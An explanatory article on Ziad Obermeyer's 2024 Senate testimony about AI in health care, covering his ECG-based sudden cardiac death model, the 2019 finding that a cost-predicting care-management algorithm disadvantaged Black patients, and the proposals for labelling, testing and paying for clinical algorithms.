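# Ziad Obermeyer's 2024 Senate Finance Committee testimony on algorithmic bias in health care

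## The hearing and Obermeyer's argument

On 8 February 2024, the US Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. One of its five witnesses was Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2019, he and three colleagues had shown that a widely used algorithm, meant to identify patients who needed extra help, selected Black patients only when they were sicker than white patients. He told the senators that AI could save lives and money but might still do more harm than good, and that government health insurance programmes could influence the outcome by choosing what to pay for.

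### Why the Finance Committee, and who testified

The Senate Finance Committee held the hearing because it has jurisdiction over those programmes. Its *Jurisdiction* page lists the health programmes under the Social Security Act, including Medicare and Medicaid, along with taxes, customs and the national debt. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Some enrollees choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. Medicaid covers people with low incomes; the federal government and the states share the cost, and the states run it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, so its payment decisions matter a great deal to anyone who wants to sell AI to American hospitals.

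Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the committee, opened by saying the hearing would focus on technology already in use in these programmes. According to the committee's printed record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), he credited some of that technology with making care more efficient but described other systems as "riddled with biases". He complained that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, did not really oversee any of it, and gave Obermeyer's 2019 finding as his main example. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, had several commitments that morning and submitted a written statement for the record. *Crapo Statement at Hearing on AI in Health Care* was much more optimistic, citing the hundreds of AI-enabled devices that had reached the market and the administrative work that software could take over from clinicians.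 The trade magazine Medical Economics counted at least 11 other senators who took part in the two-hour hearing.

The other four witnesses came at the subject from different jobs:

- Peter Shen, head of digital and automation in North America for the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers, wanted Medicare to pay for AI tools more predictably.
- Mark Sendak, who develops AI for clinical use at Duke University and helps lead a network called the Health AI Partnership, wanted federal investment for hospitals that lack the staff and equipment to use AI safely.
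- Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, wanted oversight to cover what hospitals and insurers do with an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.
- Katherine Baicker, a health economist and provost of the University of Chicago, argued that AI could steer care towards the patients who would benefit most, if somebody tested it rigorously first.

Obermeyer is both a physician and a researcher. Before moving to Berkeley, he worked in Boston, in emergency medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital and on the Harvard faculty, according to Harvard Medical School's *Ziad Obermeyer* profile. By the time of the hearing, he was seeing patients at Tséhootsooí Medical Center, a small hospital on the Navajo Nation in Fort Defiance, Arizona. His research applies machine learning, in which computers use patterns in past cases to make predictions, to the decisions doctors make.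 In the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Featured Researcher* profile (2024), he called himself "extremely narrow" because he was interested in medicine, which now included economics and psychology. Regulators often cite his work on algorithmic bias, according to the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute. He now also holds a joint appointment in computational health at the University of California, San Francisco.

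### Better decisions at lower cost

Obermeyer opened his spoken statement with doctors' mistakes rather than with bias, the subject of his 2019 study. He told Wyden that doctors have to process huge amounts of uncertain information, that errors have enormous consequences, and that he was optimistic about AI because he had made many errors himself.

In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) turns this into an argument about money. He wrote that modern medicine has excellent tests and treatments, and that the hard part is getting them to the right patient at the right time. When doctors misjudge, some patients go without care that would have helped them, and others get expensive care that does nothing for them. He argued that together these errors are a major reason American health care costs so much and delivers less than it should.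 In a footnote, he acknowledged that economists and policymakers have usually blamed bad financial incentives instead. He supported his own view with a 2015 paper whose first author, Baicker, also testified at the hearing.

If Obermeyer is right about the errors, a tool that sorts patients more accurately could make care somewhat better and somewhat cheaper, because the same predictions identify both neglected patients and patients whose treatment is a waste. Policymakers normally have to choose between these goals.

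His main example was sudden cardiac death, which happens when the heart falls into a fatal arrhythmia, or disordered rhythm. He said about 300,000 Americans die this way each year. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back into a normal rhythm, but doctors have to implant it beforehand, and they are bad at predicting who will need one. As a result, people die who could have had the device. According to the prepared statement, up to one-third of the patients who do get one never need it, so they run the risks of the implant without benefiting.

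At the hearing, Obermeyer said of the 300,000 deaths that "those deaths are preventable", but in writing he had claimed this only for "many of them". The written claim is safer, since no screening test will find everyone at risk.

He appears to have inverted the one-third figure. His footnote cites a 2004 paper on 720 patients who had survived a heart attack, had weakly pumping hearts and had received defibrillators as a precaution. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the devices stopped dangerous rhythms in 169 of those patients during the first follow-up, which averaged about 20 months, and the probability that a patient's device would have done so at least once by three years was 35 per cent. About two-thirds of patients, then, had not needed the device by that point. Some of them would have needed it later, and three years of data cannot show how many never would. Still, the study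 offers no basis for "up to one-third" as the share of wasted implants. The slip weakened his case, because better prediction is more valuable when more defibrillators go to people who don't need them.

Obermeyer said that he and colleagues in the United States and Sweden had trained an AI system to estimate a patient's risk of sudden cardiac death using only the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In his prepared statement, he described it as performing "far better" than current methods, but he gave no figures and cited no paper to support the comparison.

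### What the heart study found

They could have checked it a little over two years later, when *Nature* published the study in June 2026. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes how the study worked. The team matched more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden to national death certificates. They trained a neural network, a machine learning model built from layers of simple calculations, on this data to identify people at high risk of sudden cardiac death using a ten-second recording. The network was a standard design with 64 layers. Obermeyer told the magazine there was "nothing interesting about it" and that the interest lay in the data.

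Cardiologists now assess the risk of sudden cardiac death with an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The network put about 2.2 per cent of patients in its high-risk group, and 7 per cent of that group died of sudden cardiac death each year, compared with 4.6 per cent of patients whom the ultrasound test marked as high-risk. The signal also held up on separate data from the United States and Taiwan, so the network probably had not just learned a quirk of Swedish patients or machines.

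That is a solid improvement, though "far better" is generous for a gap between 4.6 and 7. The stronger result is that more than 86 per cent of the patients the network singled out had not been flagged by the ultrasound test, so current practice would probably have missed most of them. But a test can be right about 2.2 per cent of patients and still miss a large share of the people who go on to die suddenly, so we cannot tell from the death rate inside the group how many of the 300,000 the test could save.

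The researchers then tried to find out which features of the ECG the network was using. They built a second model that altered a real low-risk patient's ECG step by step until the first network rated it as high-risk, and they watched how the waveform changed. Cardiologists already knew most of the changes, but one was new to the medical literature. It was a slight slurring in aVL, one of the standard views of the heart that an ECG records. The team thinks it may reflect electrical signals breaking up as they pass through scarred muscle. Heart scans from some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring, but Obermeyer called the link preliminary because nobody has yet confirmed it with biopsies.

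The study tested whether the network could predict deaths, so it does not show that doctors should start implanting defibrillators based on its predictions. Finding out whether patients live longer when doctors act on them would take a different kind of study. Sumeet Chugh, a specialist in preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center who had no part in the work, told Scientific American that much more research was needed first. Obermeyer partly agreed, saying he would not suggest that anyone get a defibrillator because of the ECG result alone. He proposed using it to decide who should have further tests.

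Obermeyer's promise of lower costs has less evidence behind it than his promise of better prediction. If most of the people the network identifies are new candidates for testing and perhaps surgery, spending will rise at first. Savings would have to come from the other half of the plan he gave the committee, which is to stop implanting devices in people at low risk. He did not estimate the net effect. The money may still be well spent. Baicker testified that even very expensive care is worth it when it lengthens or improves a patient's life.

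Sudden cardiac death was the example that excited him most, but he also told the committee about similar opportunities in testing for heart attacks and in mammography. He described early results suggesting that AI could spot signs of violence in injured patients' X-rays, and new antibiotics that AI had found in drug libraries that human researchers had passed over for decades. He thinks such work is held back largely by a shortage of usable data. "Good AI starts with good data," HCPLive (2026) quoted him as saying when the heart study came out, adding that data like his were "incredibly hard to access".

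### How the same tools do harm

Halfway through his testimony, Obermeyer told the committee that despite his optimism, he worried AI could do more harm than good unless researchers, companies and government acted.

His example was software that helps health systems choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give patients with complex chronic illness extra support, such as contact with a nurse and easier appointments, in the hope of keeping them out of hospital. He said the aim was good, but the problem came from a technical choice that is easy to overlook. An algorithm of this kind learns to predict one recorded variable, known as its label. The developers wanted to predict patients' future health needs, but no dataset records those, so they used future health care costs as a proxy, or measurable substitute.

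Cost partly reflects need, since sick people run up bills, but it also reflects access to care. People who face discrimination or other barriers to care have less money spent on them than equally sick people who don't, so an algorithm that predicts costs will rank them as less in need. Obermeyer's study had compared Black and white patients, and he argued that the same would happen to poorer, rural and less educated patients, and to any other group that gets less care than it needs.

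Obermeyer did not compare the heart study with the care management software, but the comparison is useful. The heart study's label came from death certificates, which record something very close to the event doctors want to prevent, while the software's label did not closely measure what anyone wanted to know. Both make predictions from past data, so an objection to machine learning as such would apply to both.

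Obermeyer saw a related danger in insurance. In 2023 the news outlet STAT had reported on Medicare Advantage insurers that used algorithms in denying claims. If staff have unjustly refused some patients' claims in the past, he wrote, an algorithm that learns from those refusals will repeat them at scale and "forever" unless someone intervenes. This is a sound warning about how such systems learn, but there was not yet enough evidence that it described what had happened at those insurers. Mello noted, in written answers that the Senate Finance Committee printed with the record, that litigation and other investigations were still establishing the facts.

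### The government as a demanding customer

In his prepared statement, Obermeyer argued that Medicare, Medicaid and the other programmes the committee oversees "should be willing to pay for AI" but should not accept the flawed products that the market often produces.

Obermeyer's argument rests on economic incentives. Companies build what customers will buy, and too many customers had been buying cost predictions labelled as predictions of health risk. Public programmes are large enough to change that. If they announce in advance which criteria an algorithm must meet and how much they will pay for one that does, developers have a reason to build it, and the government does not have to design anything itself. He set out three demands for these programmes to make, on honest labelling, outside testing and price. He also disclosed that he worked with public and private organisations, and a footnote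 mentions a company he co-founded, Dandelion Health, that offers testing of the kind he recommended.

The plan depends on the customer being able to tell a good algorithm from a bad one, and checking whether an algorithm's predictions came true would not have been enough. Obermeyer wrote that the biased algorithms had accurately predicted that Black patients would generate lower costs.

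## How predicting costs disadvantaged Black patients

Black patients had lower costs only when compared with equally ill white patients. In the 2019 study behind Obermeyer's claim, Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients, and were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. The researchers found the bias by comparing Black and white patients with the same risk score, which an algorithm assigns to each patient and hospitals use to rank patients for extra help.

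### Same score, worse health

Obermeyer wrote the study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, with Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the journal *Science* published it in 2019. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the team found the problem by chance while examining the effects of care management programmes. Companies rarely let outsiders study their algorithms, but a hospital that had bought this one shared its data. The team could therefore see the algorithm's inputs, the label it was trained to predict, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

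The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. Anyone who scored above the 97th percentile was automatically put forward for the hospital's care management programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help.

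To measure health, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the algorithm's prediction covered. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Because a count of diagnoses is a poor measure of severity, the team also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical research, the team estimated that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6 per cent difference in death rates, and the difference in glycated haemoglobin a 30 per cent difference.

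The same scores looked fair when the team checked them against costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score well calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score, Y is the outcome and E means the average, the condition is:

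E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

At every level of the algorithm's score, Black and white patients had roughly equal costs, so a company that tested its algorithm only against costs would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

### How an accurate prediction went wrong

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, to predict a patient's total costs for the following year. Its developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs.

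The bias began with the care that patients received. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. An algorithm trained to predict costs therefore gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so Black patients have to be sicker to get above the hospital's cut-off.

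In a hypothetical example, two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One gets all the care she needs, and her bills next year come to $8,000. The other faces barriers to care, and her bills come to $6,000. The hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted costs are above $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures exactly selects only the first patient.

More data or a more sophisticated model would not help the second patient, because the model predicted her costs correctly. Leaving out race would not help her either, because the barriers have already lowered her costs. In the paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The two women would rank equally if the hospital used their number of conditions instead.

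The paper suggests two broad reasons why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Poverty makes it harder to use health care even with insurance, because people lack transport or can't get away from work or children. Race also matters more directly, through discrimination and through relationships between doctors and patients. The researchers cited a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with getting care late.

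Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin praised the study in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, but objected to how it described these causes. The paper had attributed part of the gap to "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system, and mentioned these patients' reduced trust in the system. Benjamin wanted the researchers to call the cause racism. She wrote that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as they are "valued less", and that the problem was a medical industry that had not earned their trust.

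We cannot tell from the cost data how much of the $1,801 comes from discrimination and how much from poverty or distance, so Obermeyer and his colleagues had some reason to be cautious. But Benjamin's criticism is hard to dismiss on practical grounds, because changing the label would give Black patients a fairer place in one programme's ranking without closing the gap in ordinary care that produced the misleading costs. She called for a shift from tools that assess individual patients' risk to tools that examine how institutions produce it.

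### How many places were at stake

The study's most famous result is that the Black share of patients selected automatically would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent without the bias. In the simulation behind this result, the researchers compared a white patient above the 97th-percentile line with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the line were equally healthy.

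No hospital could run this procedure in advance, because it uses the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the algorithm was predicting. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures how unequal the cut-off was, though people often misread it as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the whole rise to changing the label from cost to illness.

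The researchers tested a change of label separately, and the effect was smaller. They built three new algorithms that excluded race and differed only in the label they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes each algorithm's highest-risk group, the patients at or above the 97th percentile.

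| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, but it captured almost as much of the avoidable cost (18.2 per cent against 18.7), which is what a care management programme can hope to save. An algorithm trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than either, and selected more Black patients than the one trained on total costs. So even a hospital that cared only about its budget would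 have had a reason to stop using total costs as the label.

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme and could have corrected for bias in the scores, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. The paper concludes that doctors undid a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent, so chance could easily explain it.

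We cannot tell from these figures whether the hospital would have chosen more fairly without an algorithm. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always make that comparison. In his team's unpublished analyses of algorithms in health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than people were.

The study did not measure what happened to the patients who missed out on care management. Obermeyer wrote in his prepared statement to the Senate that the design had caused "untold harm". Powers was more careful in an interview with the HMP Global Learning Network. He said there was moderate-quality evidence that care management improves how patients rate their own health and sometimes prevents unnecessary emergency visits and hospital admissions, so it was reasonable to infer real consequences for people who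 were passed over. His inference is probably right, but the size of the harm is unknown.

### The manufacturer's check and its reply

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. This is strong evidence that the bias was not limited to one hospital, especially because the manufacturer had the most to lose from confirming it.

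The researchers and the company then rebuilt the algorithm together. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. A summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, gives 86 per cent, but the paper's figures do not support that. The rebuilt version was an experiment, and the researchers said they hoped to bring the improvements into a future version of the product through an unpaid collaboration with the company.

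The paper does not name the manufacturer, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and the product as Impact Pro. In a statement quoted in Susan Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model predicted costs well, but called their conclusions "misleading". It said hospitals should combine the cost model with many other kinds of information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

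This has some merit. Vogeli worked at Partners HealthCare, a Boston health system that used Optum's algorithm. She said that only about 15 per cent of the possible candidates for its programme were identified by a high score alone, according to *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), a trade-press report that Awesome Capital reposted on a blog. Staff found most of the others by reviewing patients' chronic conditions and use of care. But Partners had added those checks partly because it noticed that high scores clustered in wealthy neighbourhoods, and in 2019 it switched to a tool that used only chronic conditions. At the hospital in the study, doctors' judgement had very little effect.

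Optum hardened its position in 2020. In a story that Massive Science republished as *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans*, a spokesman told the magazine *Undark* that one health system had used the tool in a way "completely inconsistent with any recommended use". He said the tool was meant to model future costs, not to help doctors make decisions about care. His account is hard to reconcile with the company's first statement, which described the cost model as one of the elements "intended to be used to select patients for clinical engagement programs". According to Awesome Capital, Optum also marketed Impact Pro as a way to find the people who would benefit most from such programmes.

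Obermeyer agreed that the algorithm was not biased as a predictor of cost. He told *Undark* that everybody knew it predicted cost, yet "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk", and he included researchers like himself in the criticism. The paper supports his point that the practice was common, citing a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted costs.

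### When cost is the right thing to predict

Predicting costs is suitable for tasks such as planning a hospital's budget or setting Medicare's payments to private insurers. Medicare pays these insurers more for patients it expects to be expensive, so that they have less reason to avoid sick people. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares a new model for setting those payments, called Franklin, with the existing HCC formula. In reality, 16.0 per cent of Black beneficiaries were in the tenth of people with the lowest costs. Franklin predicted 15.8 per cent, while HCC predicted only 10.1 per cent.

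That improves forecasting. It is less clearly an improvement for Black patients if their costs are low because they struggle to get care, since Medicare would then pay insurers less to look after them. The prediction could reinforce the gap in spending even though nobody would be misreading it.

### Chronic conditions are a proxy too

A count of chronic conditions can also understate need, because a condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes this point about diabetes. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so doctors may miss more of their diabetes, and an algorithm trained on diagnoses would underestimate their risk. In the 2019 sample, Black patients were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94). If doctors were missing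 some of their illnesses, the gap in health was wider than the study found.

A more basic objection, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, is that the sickest patients may not be the ones a programme can help most. A hospital wants to know how much each patient would benefit from extra help. Instead of answering this causal question, it assumes that the neediest patients will benefit most.

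*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* tested that assumption among Medicaid patients. Some care teams contacted the patients with the highest predicted risk, and others those with the highest predicted benefit. Patients chosen for predicted benefit had meaningfully fewer acute care visits afterwards, though the two groups were about equally easy to reach and engage. The patients chosen for benefit tended to be at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis, an insurance denial or a new need for social services. Those chosen for risk more often had several established illnesses and already used hospitals heavily, so a team built to supplement primary care could help them less. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

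The finding weakens the case for chronic conditions as the ideal label, but it does little to support using total costs instead. According to the 2019 paper, care management works mainly by preventing sudden crises, and it increases spending on things like primary care and help at home. A patient can be very expensive for reasons that care management won't change.

### Later tests

The hospital's records are confidential, so the researchers released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical properties, and others have since reanalysed the case. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom* (November 2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the actual number. The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients', in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions. The paper also compared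 new models trained to predict cost or health, and the racial gap was 0.47 conditions smaller when the model was trained on health.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, tested whether an auditor could spot the bad label with much less data. Its method, AEquity, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and identified the one that produced the least bias using records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. If the method works elsewhere, small hospitals could check a label before anyone builds an algorithm around it.

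Reanalyses of one hospital's patients can confirm the original result but cannot show how common the problem is. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) is more useful for that because it used a survey that represents the whole US population. Models trained on spending in that survey showed a similar bias, and simple statistical corrections reduced it significantly.

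Evidence on other companies' products is thinner. Mullainathan said it was "truly inconceivable to me that anyone else's algorithm doesn't suffer from this", according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. But the consulting firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models on Medicare data and reported no sign of racial bias under a definition from the *Science* paper. Models that use diagnoses and ignore past spending might well do better, but Milliman was checking a product it sells, and any gaps in doctors' diagnoses would also affect its measure of sickness.

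## What Obermeyer asked of Medicare and Medicaid, and where other witnesses differed

In his prepared statement, Obermeyer asked Medicare and Medicaid to judge any algorithm they might pay for on three points. Developers would have to say exactly what the algorithm predicts. Someone other than the developer would check its predictions on data the developer had not used, both overall and for groups that the law protects from discrimination. The price would depend on how much the product improved health or saved on later care.

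Obermeyer went further in his written answers to senators, which the Senate Finance Committee printed with the hearing. He wanted Congress to require accurate labelling and independent testing before anyone used a tool on patients, not only before Medicare paid for it.

### Naming the label

Honest labelling is the easiest of his proposals to carry out. The developer of an algorithm that predicts costs could not claim that it predicts "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer told Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey that this would help educate buyers. Hospital staff who read that a tool predicts spending would realise they probably shouldn't use it to decide who needs care.

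A federal rule called HTI-1 already did some of this. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software, had published it a month before the hearing. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's output, its intended use and a description of its training data.

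That comes close to what Obermeyer wanted, though a developer might describe the output as a "risk score" and leave out the label. The rule also applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a hospital or insurer that bought an algorithm separately might get none of this information.

ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. In December 2025, it proposed to drop these disclosures, known as AI "model cards", along with developers' duties to manage the risks of their tools. Its reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's preference for less AI regulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than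 the 34 ONC first proposed. It still drops the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October 2026, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), so in early December the disclosure requirement is still in force for a few more weeks.

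ONC's doubts about usefulness deserve some weight. Busy nurses are unlikely to read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. Even Sendak, whose team at Duke designed a short label for AI tools that helped inspire HTI-1, told the committee that a label written for clinicians lacks the information a hospital needs to decide whether to buy a tool. But the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so there had been little time to show whether it was useful. Obermeyer was also asking for just one fact, which a developer could supply with almost no effort.

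### What an accuracy test would miss

Obermeyer argued that testers can check an algorithm without understanding how it works, by running it on new patients' records and comparing its predictions with what happened. In his prepared statement, he said this comes down to one question: "is the algorithm predicting what it's supposed to predict, accurately and equitably?" Testing this way lets the developer keep its trade secrets, and nobody has to work out which of many possible technical faults caused a bias.

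He is right that outsiders can learn a lot this way. His own team found the bias by comparing risk scores with patients' health, without studying the algorithm's internal calculations. But the answer to his question depends mostly on how "supposed to" is interpreted.

The algorithm his team studied would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs for both Black and white patients. A larger and more diverse set of test data would not expose the problem, because patients who struggle to get care have low costs in that data too.

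Besides accuracy, the safeguard therefore requires the developer to name the label honestly and somebody to decide when it is the wrong label for the job. Obermeyer told Senator Benjamin Cardin of Maryland that people should be able to see whether an algorithm is "predicting a good thing or a bad thing" and judge for themselves. But he did not say who should have the power to reject a label, or what should happen if a hospital buys an honestly labelled cost-predicting algorithm and still uses it to choose patients for extra help.

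This is a serious gap because, by Obermeyer's own account, people had used the algorithm to predict risk even though they knew it predicted cost. Better labelling would have made that harder to excuse but might not have stopped them.

A large customer can close the gap by choosing for itself what a tool must predict. If Medicare offers to pay for tools that predict kidney failure, a tool that predicts spending doesn't qualify, however accurate it is. Obermeyer's payment scheme would work in much the same way.

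### A price announced in advance

Obermeyer set out the scheme in a written answer to Wyden. He thought developers were underinvesting in useful products because they could not tell what Medicare would pay for. His solution resembles an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet. Donors have used these commitments to encourage companies to supply vaccines to poor countries.

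Obermeyer proposed that CMS start with an expensive health problem, such as dialysis, end-stage heart failure, frailty or osteoporosis. The agency would estimate the value of running a good tool on one patient, then announce what it would pay hospitals and doctors for each use. It would pay only if the tool had met targets for accuracy and equity on a third party's data.

The price would start well above the cost of running the software, to give developers a reason to invest. It would then fall on a fixed schedule, and CMS could eventually switch to paying for the result it wanted, such as keeping a patient off dialysis. Obermeyer also suggested paying more for more accurate tools, so that the first company to qualify would not gain a monopoly.

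Here is how CMS might set the starting price, using invented numbers. Hospitals run a tool on 1,000 patients, and doctors act on its predictions. Between them, the patients gain two years of life, which CMS values at $100,000 each. Medicare avoids $180,000 of later treatment but pays $50,000 for follow-up tests. The value of each run is:

($200,000 + $180,000 − $50,000) ÷ 1,000 = $330

So CMS should pay at most $330 per run of the tool. Of that, $130 is what each run saves in treatment after the cost of the tests, and $200 is the value of longer lives. At any price above $130, Medicare's total spending goes up. The longer lives may well be worth the extra spending, but Obermeyer had promised the committee both better health and lower costs.

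The calculation also assumes that doctors act on the predictions. If they ignored half of them, and the benefits and costs both fell by half, the tool would be worth only $165 a run, even though its accuracy would be the same. A test on stored records can measure how well a tool predicts, but CMS also needs to know what happens when doctors use it.

### What to test

Mello focused her testimony on this problem. She belongs to a group that reviews AI tools before they are used in Stanford's hospitals and clinics, which treat over a million patients a year. She told the committee that people tend to trust a computer's advice and miss its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. She doubted that doctors would carefully edit software-drafted replies to patients' emails, as the companies selling the software assume. She compared AI to cars, whose safety depends on driving licences and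 rules of the road as well as good design.

Mello wanted to put duties on hospitals as well as developers. She suggested adding a requirement to the conditions hospitals must already meet to treat Medicare patients: they would have to vet AI tools before using them and monitor them afterwards. At Stanford, data scientists check each tool for bias and usefulness, while ethicists ask patients, clinicians and developers what worries them. Their recommendations sometimes stop a tool from going into use. Mello didn't want Congress to write detailed technical standards into law, because nobody knows what the right standards will be in two years.

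The 2019 study supports her emphasis on how people use a tool, since doctors' judgement did little to correct the biased scores. A review before the hospital adopted the algorithm might also have caught that it predicted costs when the aim was to find patients in need. But reviewers would have had to ask what the algorithm predicted, and a hospital can treat a review as a formality.

A later federal rule does put some responsibility on users. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty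 would cover many tools, but because it depends on a tool's inputs, it would not cover an algorithm that uses none of those characteristics but has a biased label. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such an algorithm.

### Who does the testing

Sendak agreed that outside testing was necessary but said it was not sufficient. The same algorithm can work well in one hospital and badly in another, because their patients, computer systems and working routines differ. It can also get worse over time. He wanted each hospital to test a tool on its own past records, then run it in a "silent trial" on current patients, without letting the results affect their care. A hospital that adopted the tool would keep monitoring the results.

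Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a gastroenterologist, told Sendak, "The small little rural hospital isn't going to do it."

Sendak had already conceded that most hospitals lack the staff and equipment, and he wanted the federal government to pay for both. He proposed a network in which experienced hospitals would help those just starting out. Congress had funded similar support about 15 years earlier, through 62 regional centres that helped health care organisations adopt electronic records. He argued that central testing alone could not keep up with thousands of health care organisations and a rapidly growing number of products. But local testing can be inconsistent. When his Health AI Partnership asked ten organisations how they checked algorithms for equity, they gave different answers.

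Mello suggested that shared "assurance labs" do the technical tests for hospitals that can't do them, while each hospital looks at how its own staff use the tool. A coalition with 1,400 members was already developing common standards, and Obermeyer wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into a national system of such labs. Mello warned that the labs would need adequate funding.

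Shen saw less need for anything new. The FDA already reviews many clinical AI products before companies can sell them, and he said its process was sufficient and addressed concerns about bias. That may be true of the scanning and diagnostic software that Siemens Healthineers sells, but it is less reassuring about software that ranks patients for care management, which probably isn't among the products he was describing.

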